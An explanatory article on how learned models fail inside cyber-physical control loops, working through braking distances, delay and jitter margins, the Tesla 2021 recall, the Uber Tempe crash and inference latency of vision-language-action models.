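# How machine learning fails inside cyber-physical systems: late predictions, sensor and actuator faults, and drift

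## What is a cyber-physical system, and where does machine learning sit in it?

A cyber-physical system consists of a physical process, the sensors that measure it, and the computers that control it through actuators such as motors, valves and brakes. Examples include cars with automatic braking, drones, robot arms, insulin pumps and chemical reactors. Engineers call the physical process the plant. Traditionally, they wrote the control rules by hand from equations that describe the plant. Machine learning now produces a growing share of these rules. A learned model is a function with parameters fitted to examples, which take the place of a written specification.

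Such a model can do well in testing and still cause an accident. Its output may arrive too late, depend on a faulty sensor, or go to a brake that no longer delivers its full force. The machine may also have changed since the engineers collected their data. An ordinary test score doesn't reflect these problems, because the test leaves out the loop in which the model works.

### The control loop

A control loop is the repeated cycle of measuring, computing and acting, in which each action changes the next measurement. In cruise control, a sensor measures the car's speed, a controller compares it with the speed the driver has set, and the engine delivers more or less power. When a hill slows the car, the next measurement shows the lower speed and the controller increases the power. The great advantage of feedback is that it can correct for the hill without anyone having predicted it, but this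 depends on every part of the loop. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the international standard for electronic safety in cars, defines a system as relating at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator with one another.

*SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of fault tolerance in cyber-physical systems, describes the loop with a few equations. Time advances in steps, numbered k.

- The plant: xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ). The state x (for a car, its position and speed) changes with the command u and with disturbances w, such as wind.
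- The sensors: yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ). The measurement y depends on the state and on noise v.
- The state estimate: x̂ₖ. An estimator computes it from past measurements and commands, usually with the help of a model of f and h.
- The controller: uₖ = π(x̂ₖ, rₖ). It computes the command from the state estimate and a goal r, such as a set speed.

The system needs an estimator because sensors rarely measure the quantity that the controller needs. A camera, for example, produces pixels, which the estimator must convert into a distance. The controller therefore acts only on the estimate, x̂, and the equations do not guarantee that x̂ matches the true value, x.

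The control period is the fixed time between successive commands to the actuators. With a period of 0.1 s, the computer issues ten commands a second, and each typically stays in force until the next replaces it. Latency is the time from a measurement to the action based on it, and it can be longer than one control period.

### A car that has to stop

For example, a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. A learned model estimates the distance to the obstacle, and the car brakes at 6 m/s² once the estimate falls to 45 m.

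A car braking from speed v at a constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a, which here is 400/12 = 33.3 m. Before braking, it travels another 4 m at full speed during the normal latency of 0.2 s. If the estimate is right, the car therefore stops with 45 − 33.3 − 4 = 7.7 m to spare. It hits the obstacle if the latency exceeds (45 − 33.3)/20 = 0.58 s.

The calculation assumes that braking is constant once it begins. Real brakes need time to build up force, and grip varies along the road. Both would change the figures, but delay, distance and braking force would still draw on the same 7.7 m.

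### Three places for a learned model

Engineers can put a learned model in any of three places in Bulusu's equations. In cars, the most common place is the estimator, where the model turns camera images or laser scans into objects, distances and speeds. The distance model in the braking example is one of these. The typical self-driving architecture in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) has eight computer-vision components in its perception stage, and the modules that merge their outputs and locate the vehicle on a map may also be learned.

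A learned model can also stand in for f and predict what the plant or its surroundings will do next. In a reactor, it might predict the temperature ten minutes ahead. In a car, the predictions include the behaviour of other people. The National Academies, for example, describe components that output a set of places where a pedestrian may be heading. Such a set is only useful to a planner if its stated probability is accurate, meaning that sets assigned 99% contain the pedestrian's true destination 99 times out of 100.

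Finally, the model can replace π and choose the action. Engineers may train a controller by trial and error in simulation, or fit it to recordings of human operators. In robotics, a policy maps measurements directly to actions, without a separate estimate. The largest such policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

Where the learned model sits affects what engineers can check. If only the estimator is learned, they can still analyse the controller in the usual way, for instance by calculating how large a distance error the braking rule tolerates (7.7 m in the example). A policy that maps pixels directly to brake pressure produces no intermediate distance estimate that they could compare with a second sensor. Systems commonly combine these placements, and a single vehicle may have learned models in all three places.

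### Why accuracy on a test set is a poor measure of safety

Engineers usually evaluate a learned model by running it on held-out data and averaging the errors. In such a test, the model's answer to one item doesn't affect the next item, but in a control loop it does. Suppose engineers train a steering model on recordings of careful drivers, who stay near the middle of the lane. A small steering error moves the car slightly to one side. The next image then comes from a position that is rarer in the recordings, so the model is likely to be less accurate there and its next error may be larger. The test set contains only positions that the careful drivers visited, not those that the model's own mistakes produce.

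The order of the errors matters too. Two models might each deliver a distance every 0.1 s and miss the obstacle in 10 out of 1,000 images, which gives both an accuracy of 99%. If the first model's misses are far apart, they delay braking in the example by at most 0.1 s, or 2 m. If the second model's misses come in a row just as the car reaches the 45 m mark, braking starts 1 s late. The car then travels an extra 20 m when it had only 7.7 m to spare, so it hits the obstacle.

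A model that underestimates distance by 8 m and one that overestimates it by 8 m get the same score if the score is the average size of the error. Underestimating makes the car stop early, which is a nuisance and occasionally a hazard for the traffic behind, while overestimating causes a collision.

A fixed test set also doesn't measure response time, so a model that responds in 20 milliseconds gets the same score as one that takes two seconds, in which time the car travels 40 m. The delay can also come from outside the model. Bulusu points out that a controller may be provably stable at the sampling rate its designers assumed, but an overrunning task in the operating system can then push the latency past the limit without any visible sign.

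Accuracy still matters, because a model that cannot find obstacles in a test will not find them on the road. But it is only a rough guide to safety, since feedback also corrects errors. If a distance estimate is off by 10 m when the obstacle is 150 m away, the error has no effect as long as the estimate is right by the time the car is about 45 m away. A model with a larger average error could well be safer.

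A National Academies report finds that learned components have significant error rates, partly because sensors give an incomplete picture and partly because the methods are statistical. Training minimises the average error, often by doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. The report concludes that current learned components therefore fall short of safety-critical standards. It proposes dividing the operating conditions into scenarios and requiring a separate level of accuracy in each, with stricter targets where errors do more harm. This would address the averaging problem but not, by itself, problems involving feedback or time. To check for those, engineers have to run the model in the loop, in simulation or on a test track.

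### Unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in controlled systems, starts from the commands rather than from a model's accuracy. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) defines an unsafe control action as one that "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard". A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which the handbook illustrates with an aircraft's automatic brakes, and each has a counterpart in the car.

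- The controller does not give the command when safety needs it. The aircraft lands and the brakes do not engage; the car reaches 45 m and no brake command follows.
- The controller gives the command when it does harm. The aircraft brakes during a normal take-off; the car brakes hard on an empty motorway with a lorry close behind. Braking too weakly or on one side only also belongs here.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The aircraft brakes too long after touchdown; the car begins to brake 0.6 s after the measurement.
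- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. The aircraft releases its brakes before it has slowed to taxiing speed; the car releases them while it is still rolling towards the obstacle.

Whether an action is safe depends on context. Aircraft need a brake command even though braking is sometimes dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving taxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian across a street after its perception software misclassified the situation and its planner began to pull over. Pulling over is usually the cautious choice for a car in trouble, but in this case the safe action was to stay still.

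As the taxi also illustrates, such commands tend to come from errors in the controller's internal picture of the plant. STPA calls this picture the process model, and it is close to the state estimate above. Thomas (2013) observes in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* that accidents often occur when the process model is incorrect. The handbook uses the process model to work out which sensors are necessary. For example, automatic brakes must engage on landing, so the controller has to detect that the aircraft has landed, which requires feedback such as a switch that closes under the weight on the wheels. If a learned model replaces the switch, the same reasoning applies, but the feedback now has an error rate.

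### How long a fault may last

An unsafe command does not always cause harm immediately, which can leave time to prevent it. The car standard ISO 26262 calls this time the fault tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event, assuming no safety mechanism intervenes. The system must detect the fault and react to it within this interval, so even a monitor with an excellent detection rate is useless if its alarm comes later.

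In the braking example, if a fault blocks the brake command when the car reaches 45 m, and the hazardous event is the point at which a collision becomes unavoidable, the interval is 0.58 s. If a backup system needs the normal 0.2 s to get from its own measurement to the brakes, 0.38 s remain for detecting the fault.

The length of the interval depends on which event ends it. Measured to the impact itself, the interval would be 45/20 = 2.25 s, and an engineer who relied on that figure would design a backup that brakes far too late. Jones and colleagues report that, in practice, companies can record the start of a fault precisely but set the onset of the hazardous event by subjective judgement, and they propose replacing that judgement with a computed hazard score. Five years earlier, *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) criticized the standard for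 requiring engineers to identify and divide up the interval with very little guidance on how to do so.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and ISO states that its guidelines leave out the nominal performance of a system. This makes some errors of learned models hard to classify. A broken camera cable is clearly a malfunction with a starting time. But when a distance model misjudges an unusual trailer while all the hardware is working, it is hard to say when the fault began, or whether there was one.

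### The conditions a system is built for

Any such calculation holds only under certain conditions. If a wet road limited braking to 4 m/s² instead of 6, the car would need 50 m to stop and would hit the obstacle even with no latency. Designers therefore state an operational design domain. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, defines it as the operating conditions for which a driving automation system is specifically designed. These can include weather, place, time of day and road type.

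Listing the conditions in which a car may drive does not keep the car within them. According to guidance from the University of York, the vehicle should detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing control back to a human driver or by reaching a minimum risk condition. The National Academies identify the weak point in this arrangement, which is that the car's systems can misjudge the conditions. A car that may drive only on motorways, by day and in good weather would use satellite positioning to check the first condition and cameras to check the other two. If a learned model judges whether there is fog, an error in that judgement is also an error about whether the car should be driving at all. Even within the stated conditions, a car on a public road will sooner or later meet an object that appears nowhere in the training data.

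### Four failure families

*Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) groups the causes of unsafe control actions by where they occur in the control loop: feedback that arrives late, inaccurate measurements, actuators that respond late or wrongly, and components that change over time. These correspond to four families of failure for a learned model. With an actuator fault, the command may be correct but carried out in a dangerous way. Accidents can combine several families, and in the braking example they all reduce the same margin.

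| Failure family | What goes wrong in the loop | Path to an unsafe action in the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Late prediction | Latency grows, or varies from cycle to cycle | The distance was right when the camera took the image, but the car is closer by the time it brakes |
| Sensor fault | Measurements are wrong, frozen or missing | The estimate stays above 45 m and no brake command follows |
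| Actuator fault | The actuator delivers less than the command, or delivers it late | The command is correct, but the brakes produce too little force to stop the car in time |
| Drift | The plant or its surroundings change after training | A heavier load lengthens the stopping distance, and 45 m is no longer enough |

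## How does a late prediction become a wrong control action?

Lateness harms a control loop in two ways. In a single manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop, it uses up distance. In a loop that corrects continuously, such as lane keeping, the controller responds to errors that have already changed, and its corrections can make the plant swing back and forth. Four timing problems can cause this:

- **Constant delay.** Every action follows its measurement by the same time, for example 0.2 s.
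- **Jitter.** The latency varies from one cycle to the next, because the model takes longer on some inputs or because another program occupies the processor.
- **Missed deadlines.** A deadline is the latest time at which the loop can still use a result. When the model misses it, the previous command typically stays in force for another control period.
- **Stale observations.** A measurement no longer describes the plant when the system acts on it. Any of the other three problems can cause this, and so can a camera that keeps sending the same image.

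How quickly a measurement becomes stale depends on the plant. If a vehicle is moving at 20 m/s toward a stationary obstacle, a distance measurement that is 0.2 s old is wrong by 4 m. In a reactor that warms by one degree a minute, a temperature measurement of the same age is wrong by about 0.003 degrees.

A measurement also keeps aging while the command based on it is in effect. With a latency of 0.2 s and a control period of 0.1 s, the measurement is between 0.2 and 0.3 s old during that time. A single missed deadline raises the maximum age to 0.4 s.

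### The braking car with a latency of 0.6 s

The car in the braking example avoids the obstacle if the latency is at most 0.58 s. With a latency of 0.6 s, the car covers 12 of its 45 m before the brakes act, which leaves 33 m, but it needs 33.3 m to stop. At the obstacle, v² = 20² − 2 × 6 × 33 = 4, so the car hits it at 2 m/s.

Once latency exceeds the limit, the impact speed grows with the square root of the extra delay, so it rises fastest at first. It reaches 5.3 m/s at a latency of 0.7 s and 10 m/s at 1 s.

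If the latency is always 0.6 s, the designer can restore the original margin by making the car brake at 53 m instead of 45 m, since it travels 8 m in the extra 0.4 s. Jitter is harder to allow for. If the latency varies between 0.2 and 0.6 s, a threshold of 53 m is safe, but the car will often brake earlier than it needs to. Any latency above the range the designer assumed still reduces the margin.

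### Why a delayed correction overshoots

The simplest loop that shows the other effect is a carriage on a rail that has to hold a position. Let y be its distance from the target. The controller moves the carriage towards the target at a speed proportional to y:

dy/dt = −k·y(t)

With k = 5 per second, an error of 10 cm produces a speed of 50 cm/s. The carriage slows as it approaches, and the error shrinks by 63% every 0.2 s without ever changing sign. If each measurement takes a time τ to affect the motion, the equation becomes:

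dy/dt = −k·y(t − τ)

Suppose the delay is 0.4 s and the carriage has been standing 10 cm from the target when the controller starts. For the first 0.4 s, the controller acts on measurements of 10 cm, so the carriage moves at a constant 50 cm/s and ends up 10 cm beyond the target. It then continues outwards because the controller is still acting on measurements taken before the crossing. It turns round 15 cm beyond the target, then swings back to about 21 cm on the other side. All the measurements were accurate, and each command would have been right 0.4 s earlier.

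To find out how much delay the loop tolerates, one can try a solution of the form y = e^(λt). *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to the roots of living plants, takes this route. Substituting the solution into the equation gives:

λ = −k·e^(−λτ)

If λ is real, y grows or decays without oscillating. If λ is complex, y oscillates, and the real part of λ determines whether the swings grow or shrink.

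Multiplying both sides by τ and writing z for λτ gives z·e^z = −kτ. For real z, the left side has a minimum of −1/e at z = −1. A real solution, and therefore smooth decay, is possible only when kτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37.

At the limit of stability the swings neither grow nor shrink, so λ has no real part and equals iω, where ω is the frequency of the oscillation. The real part of the equation then gives cos(ωτ) = 0, which first happens at ωτ = π/2, and at that point the imaginary part gives ω = k. The limit is therefore kτ = π/2, or about 1.57.

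*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) gives the same limits for k = 1. The limits for the carriage, where k = 5 per second, are as follows.

| kτ | Delay at k = 5 per second | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/e | Up to 74 ms | The error decays without oscillating |
| Between 1/e and π/2 | 74 to 314 ms | The carriage oscillates, and the swings shrink |
| Above π/2 | Above 314 ms | The swings grow |

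Whether the loop tolerates a delay depends only on the product of k and τ, so halving k doubles the delay it tolerates. A slow model can therefore still control a plant safely if its corrections are gentle enough, but the loop then takes longer to correct a real disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The equation also assumes that the carriage changes speed instantly. A real carriage has mass and a motor that needs time to respond, and these lags usually reduce the delay that the loop tolerates.

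### The delay margin

For more complicated loops, engineers calculate the delay margin, the largest constant delay at which the loop remains stable. They imagine cutting the loop, feeding a sine wave in at one side of the cut, and comparing it with the wave that arrives at the other. In a typical loop, low-frequency waves come back larger and high-frequency waves come back smaller. The crossover frequency is the frequency at which the wave comes back the same size.

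The wave also comes back late. A correction that lags slightly still opposes the error, but one that lags by half a cycle, or 180°, adds to it. If this happens at the crossover frequency, the loop can sustain an oscillation by itself. The phase margin is how much more lag the loop can have at that frequency before the total reaches 180°.

A delay of τ shifts a wave of frequency ω by an angle of ωτ, so the delay uses up the whole phase margin when ωτ equals it. Cervin, Lincoln and colleagues (2004), in *The Jitter Margin and Its Application in the Design of Real-Time Control*, give the resulting rule:

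delay margin = phase margin / crossover frequency

The phase margin is in radians and the crossover frequency is in radians per second. In the carriage loop, the crossover frequency equals k, or 5 radians per second. Position lags speed by a quarter of a cycle, which leaves a phase margin of 90°, or π/2 radians. The delay margin is therefore (π/2)/5 ≈ 0.314 s, the same limit as before.

The rule also explains why a delay that is harmless in one machine can destabilise another. An example in *Stability margins* has a phase margin of 45° at 0.8 radians per second, which gives a delay margin of about 1 s. A loop with the same phase margin but ten times the crossover frequency would tolerate a delay of only about 0.1 s. Control engineers typically want a phase margin of at least 30° to 45°, but the delay a loop can tolerate also depends on its crossover frequency.

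The delay margin formula is only approximate for a digital controller, because sampling distorts high-frequency signals. It also requires a linear model of the whole control loop, which is a more serious problem when part of the loop is learned. If the learned model only estimates a distance, engineers can often add its latency to the analysis of an ordinary controller. But a policy that turns images directly into commands has no such linear model, so engineers may have to find its delay margin by experiment, adding artificial delay in simulation until the plant begins to oscillate.

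### Why jitter needs its own analysis

A control loop that is stable at every constant delay up to some limit can still be unstable when the delay varies below that limit. So when latency varies, engineers cannot show that the loop is stable just by checking that the longest latency is less than the delay margin.

This happens partly because jitter changes how long each command stays in force. Suppose a controller issues a command every 10 ms and the delay varies between 0 and 5 ms. If a command takes effect immediately and the next one arrives 5 ms late, the first lasts 15 ms. If the first arrives 5 ms late and the next takes effect immediately, the first lasts only 5 ms. One correction can therefore act three times as long as another of the same strength. Jitter also invalidates frequency-response analysis, which assumes that the loop responds to a sine wave in the same way whenever it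 arrives. Cervin and Eker point out that a designer can easily account for a constant latency, but that a varying or unknown one is difficult to handle.

Cervin and colleagues therefore define a separate jitter margin, the largest freely varying delay that can be added to a constant delay L with the loop still guaranteed to remain stable. They calculate it for two controllers of the same simple plant, both with a control period of 10 ms.

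| Controller | Largest constant delay | Varying delay with guaranteed stability |
|---|---|---|
| Standard feedback controller (PID) | 7.8 ms | 0 to 3.7 ms |
| Controller designed for a delay of 5 ms (LQG) | 15.5 ms | 4.8 to 11.9 ms |

With the PID controller, a constant delay of 5 ms is safe, but the calculation doesn't guarantee stability for a delay that varies between 0 and 5 ms, even though the average delay is lower. A system can therefore benefit from holding early results until a fixed time, so that every result has the same delay. The true limits for varying delay may be higher than the calculated ones, because the theorem guarantees stability below the calculated limit but doesn't prove instability above it. Cervin and colleagues consider the theorem "not very conservative", so the true limits are probably not much higher.

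The jitter margin also gives a principled way to set a deadline. Programmers often take deadlines as given or use the control period. Cervin and colleagues instead add the jitter margin to the constant delay, and the loop stays stable if every result arrives within that time. A loop just inside this limit may still oscillate for a long time, so for the controller designed for 5 ms, they also require a reserve equivalent to a phase margin of 20°. This reduces the allowable jitter to 1.4 ms and the deadline to 6.4 ms, well before the end of the 10 ms period.

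To use the method, engineers need the shortest and longest times the computation can take. They can safely underestimate the shortest time and overestimate the longest, but not the reverse. For a large learned model on a shared processor, the longest time measured in a test may well be shorter than the longest possible, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. Xu, Cervin and Årzén (2018), in *Jitter-Robust LQG Control and Real-Time Scheduling Co-Design*, later made the jitter margin a constraint in the controller's design, which leaves more room for variation but still depends on knowing its range.

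### How irregular timing corrupts a velocity

So far the measurements have been correct but old. When a model combines several measurements, bad timing can also produce an output that was never correct. Velocity is the most important example, because a single camera image shows where an object is but not how it moves, so a model has to infer the motion from successive images.

Suppose that the braking car takes an image every 0.1 s. Between two images it moves 2 m closer to the stationary obstacle, and dividing 2 m by 0.1 s gives the correct closing speed of 20 m/s. Several timing faults spoil this calculation:

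- If the images are actually 0.15 s apart but the software assumes 0.1 s, the distance shrinks by 3 m and the closing speed comes out as 30 m/s.
- If the camera delivers the same image twice, the closing speed appears to be zero. The next new image then shows two steps of movement at once, and the speed jumps to 40 m/s.
- If two images arrive in the wrong order, the obstacle appears to recede at 20 m/s. In the same way, a car ahead that is pulling away at 5 m/s appears to approach at 5 m/s.

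An estimator with an explicit formula can avoid the first error by dividing by the true interval between images, provided that each image has a timestamp from when the camera took it. A neural network that receives a stack of images may not receive those timestamps. It learns what a given shift between images means at the time spacing in its training data. At a different spacing, the same shift means something different, but each image looks the same as before, so checking images individually would not reveal the problem.

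### Tesla's recall of 2021

Tesla reported a timing fault with this kind of result to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). On 23 October 2021, the company sent a software update to drivers testing its Full Self-Driving (Beta) system. The update caused a communication fault between two of the car's chips when the car woke from a standby mode in which one of them sleeps to save power. The neural networks that process video on that chip then ran "less consistently than expected". They could produce negative velocities for other vehicles, which could lead to false collision warnings and unneeded emergency braking.

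Customers began to report false alarms the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. On cars that already had it, Tesla switched off collision warnings and emergency braking, restored older software, or both. By that evening its engineers could reproduce the fault, and on Monday they began to distribute a correction. The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla counted 39 customer reports that were or might be related to the fault, and knew of no crashes or injuries. It said the main risk was a rear-end collision if a car braked unexpectedly with another vehicle behind it.

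The correction repaired the communication between the chips, which suggests that the cause was in how the networks ran, not in what they had learned. The same networks could have passed any test on stored video. The case also shows that a timing fault doesn't always lead to a late command. In STPA terms, the car gave a brake command when braking was harmful.

The Tesla case doesn't show how much latency is dangerous, however. Tesla gave no delay in milliseconds, and "less consistently" could refer to late results, skipped images or images out of step with one another. The explanation also comes only from Tesla. Even a quick response to the fault carried a risk, because the cars had no automatic protection against real collisions while emergency braking was off.

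### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 20 m/s, the same speed as in the braking example. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The software first detected the woman by radar 5.6 s before the impact, then tracked her mainly with lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

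| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Straight ahead in the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and straight ahead in the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
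| 2.5 | Bicycle | Straight ahead in the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It treated an unknown object without a history as stationary, and it normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. The woman was walking across the lanes throughout, but each reclassification erased the earlier positions that showed this. The software also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

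As in the velocity problem above, the software lost the link between successive observations, but for a different reason. The measurements were arriving, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

The software predicted a collision only 1.2 s before impact, then suppressed braking for one second by design. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when it began. When the pause ended, the software still found that it could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. It was designed not to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (17 m/s).

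Under Uber's braking limits, the car would still have hit the woman if it had braked immediately instead of pausing for a second. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's timeline, it had about 22 m left when the pause began, and it needed 27 m to stop at the software's maximum deceleration of 7 m/s². The software also limited how quickly deceleration could build up, so reaching that maximum from zero took 1.4 s, longer than the time remaining. Under both limits, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only to roughly 15 m/s. Without them, it might have stopped the car just short of the woman. The Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 m, ignoring the time that brakes need to build up force.

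Most of the delay came earlier, in the 4.4 s between the first detection and the first correct prediction of a collision. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told investigators its revised software would have identified the woman and begun controlled braking more than 4 s before the impact. This is the company's own claim, but it fits the timeline. The changes included keeping an object's tracking history after a reclassification and allowing maximum braking to reduce the severity of a crash.

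A faster processor would have repeated the same reclassifications and the same one-second pause, so the crash is poor evidence that neural networks compute too slowly. The crash does show that each cycle can finish on time while the system takes several seconds to turn a detection into a command. Measuring the latency of a single cycle, or of the model alone, would miss this delay.

The car also had a faster emergency braking system, fitted by its manufacturer, Volvo. Uber's installation switched this system off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the system began to brake 1.4 s before the impact and avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, usually by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulations assumed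 ideal sensors, so the system would probably have performed less well in the real crash, but they illustrate how much prompt braking can help even when little time remains.

Volvo's system was off, so the only backup was the operator, who looked down for most of the last 6 s before the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

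## How long do learned models take to answer, and can the delay be hidden?

In Tempe, most of the delay came from how the software handled its classifications, but a large model can take as long just to compute its answer. *FactorDrive* (2026) describes a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. On an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor, the model took an average of 3.46 s per scene, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 69 m. Most models that steer vehicles and robots are much faster, but many still need longer than one control period. Engineers can try to shorten this time, or they can keep the machine moving sensibly while the model computes.

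### What determines the inference time

To run a neural network, a processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, assume that the slower of these two jobs sets the time for each operation:

time = max(calculations / calculations per second, bytes moved / bytes per second)

Adding up all the operations, plus any time for sending data over a network, gives an estimate of the latency. Their main example is π0, a vision-language-action model with 2.7 billion parameters. Its last part, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them into robot movements in ten passes. The estimates show what makes a model slow:

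- **Size.** Latency grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. On a Jetson Thor, a processor built to fit inside a robot, π0 takes 53 ms. A version with 16.7 billion parameters would take about 480 ms.
- **Number of passes.** With 50 refining passes instead of ten, π0 would take about twice as long. A model that produced the same movements one number at a time would need 700 passes and take about 100 times as long.
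- **Memory of the past.** If π0 also used the camera images from the last 1,000 time steps, its latency on the Thor would rise to 768 ms.
- **Network.** A B100, a data-centre processor, runs π0 in about 3 ms. If the robot reaches it over a 4G connection and a distant cloud server, the answer takes 273 ms.

The same model on the same machine can also take longer in one cycle than in the next, partly because some models do more work on some inputs. *FactorDrive*'s latency varied partly with the length of the text it generated. *FALCON* (Que, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared two models that turn camera images into a map of occupied space. The standard deviation of latency was 1.1% of the mean for the model that always does the same amount of work, and 27.5% for the one that adapts its work to the image. The adaptive model's slowest frame took 2.75 times as long as its median frame. The number of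 objects in the scene did not predict which frames would be slow.

Other programs on the same processor add to the variation. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) examines vehicles in which several networks share a processor and a later stage merges their results. The delay at the merging stage was much larger than one would expect from the variation in the individual networks. Processors also slow down when they overheat (thermal throttling), and a wireless connection can slow down at any time.

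### Why the slowest frames matter more than the mean

To isolate the processor's share of the variation, Que and colleagues ran a small image network 100,000 times on the same input.

| Processor | Slowest frame compared with the median |
|---|---|
| AMD KR260, an embedded chip with circuits configured for the task | 1.4 to 1.5 times |
| RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, otherwise idle | 2.75 times |
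| Jetson Orin, made for robots and vehicles | 1.1 to 4.4 times, depending on power mode and run |
| NVIDIA L4 in a shared data centre, worst run | 23.6 times |

The comparison favours the KR260 because it was running nothing else, while the L4 was part of a shared cluster. But even the idle RTX 4090 took far longer on its slowest frame than on its median frame. If the braking car's latency rose from its normal 0.2 s by a factor of 2.75, the car would stop with less than a metre to spare. At a factor of 4.4, it would hit the obstacle at about 8 m/s.

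Short tests tend to miss such frames, because the longest frame time that Que and colleagues observed kept growing as they ran more frames. They also gave the KR260 a fixed workload that took a median of 95.5 ms per frame, with a deadline of 100 ms. It missed the deadline in 0.07% of frames, but at ten frames a second this means one miss about every 140 s. The slowest frame took 169 ms.

*MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for vehicle processors, scores them by their 99.9th-percentile latency, which only one answer in 1,000 exceeds. Its designers chose this level as a compromise, since estimating rarer delays takes more samples and a run already lasts about a day. At ten frames a second, one frame every 100 seconds on average can exceed this latency, and the score doesn't limit by how much.

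*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measured the effect of added delay on the control loop in a driving simulation. With up to 100 ms of added delay, the cars completed 92 to 100% of their routes. At 150 ms, collisions rose sharply, and at 200 ms the cars completed at most 8% of routes and collided in at least 83%. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) found a much smaller effect with other driving models, where speeding up inference from one frame a second to 20 improved the driving score by only 20%. How much latency is dangerous depends on the vehicle, the controller and the task, as expected from the delay margin.

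### Action chunks

Robot arms often receive 50 commands a second, so the control period is 20 ms. Most large models can't answer that quickly, so they predict an action chunk, a sequence of H future actions, in one pass. A chunk of 50 actions covers one second of movement. Jiang and colleagues estimate that lengthening the chunk from 50 actions to 250 adds only 11% to π0's latency on a B100.

The simplest robots stand still while the model computes the next chunk. To avoid these pauses, a robot can carry on with the old chunk in the meantime, which is called asynchronous execution. The delay in control steps is then:

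d = floor(δ/Δt)

Here δ is the inference time, Δt is the control period, and "floor" means rounding down. If the robot takes an image at step t, the new chunk is ready at step t + d. The first d actions in the chunk were meant for steps that have already passed, so the robot skips them.

The old chunk has to last until the new one is ready. If inference takes d steps and the robot executes s of the H actions in each chunk, s must be at least d and at most H − d, so a chunk needs at least 2d actions. *Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) points out that the robot therefore always acts on old information. The image behind an action is d steps old at best and d + s steps old at worst. With d = 13 and s = 25, the worst case is 38 steps, or 760 ms.

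In *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Agouzoul (2026) calculates d for π0 from the estimates of Jiang and colleagues, and measures the latency of SmolVLA, a smaller model of the same kind. The last column shows how the carriage from the previous section, with k = 5 per second, would behave at each delay.

| Model and hardware | Latency | d at 50 Hz | Carriage loop |
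|---|---|---|---|
| π0 on an RTX 4090, estimated | 31 ms | 1 | Decays smoothly |
| π0 on a Jetson Thor, estimated | 53 ms | 2 | Decays smoothly |
| π0 on a B100 over 4G and a slow cloud link, estimated | 273 ms | 13 | Oscillates, and the swings shrink |
| SmolVLA on an RTX 3090, measured | 405 ms | 20 | The swings grow |

The last column is only a rough guide, because a robot arm differs from a carriage and a policy that plans a second ahead does not just respond in proportion to an error. It still shows that these latencies range from harmless to destabilizing for a fairly slow loop.

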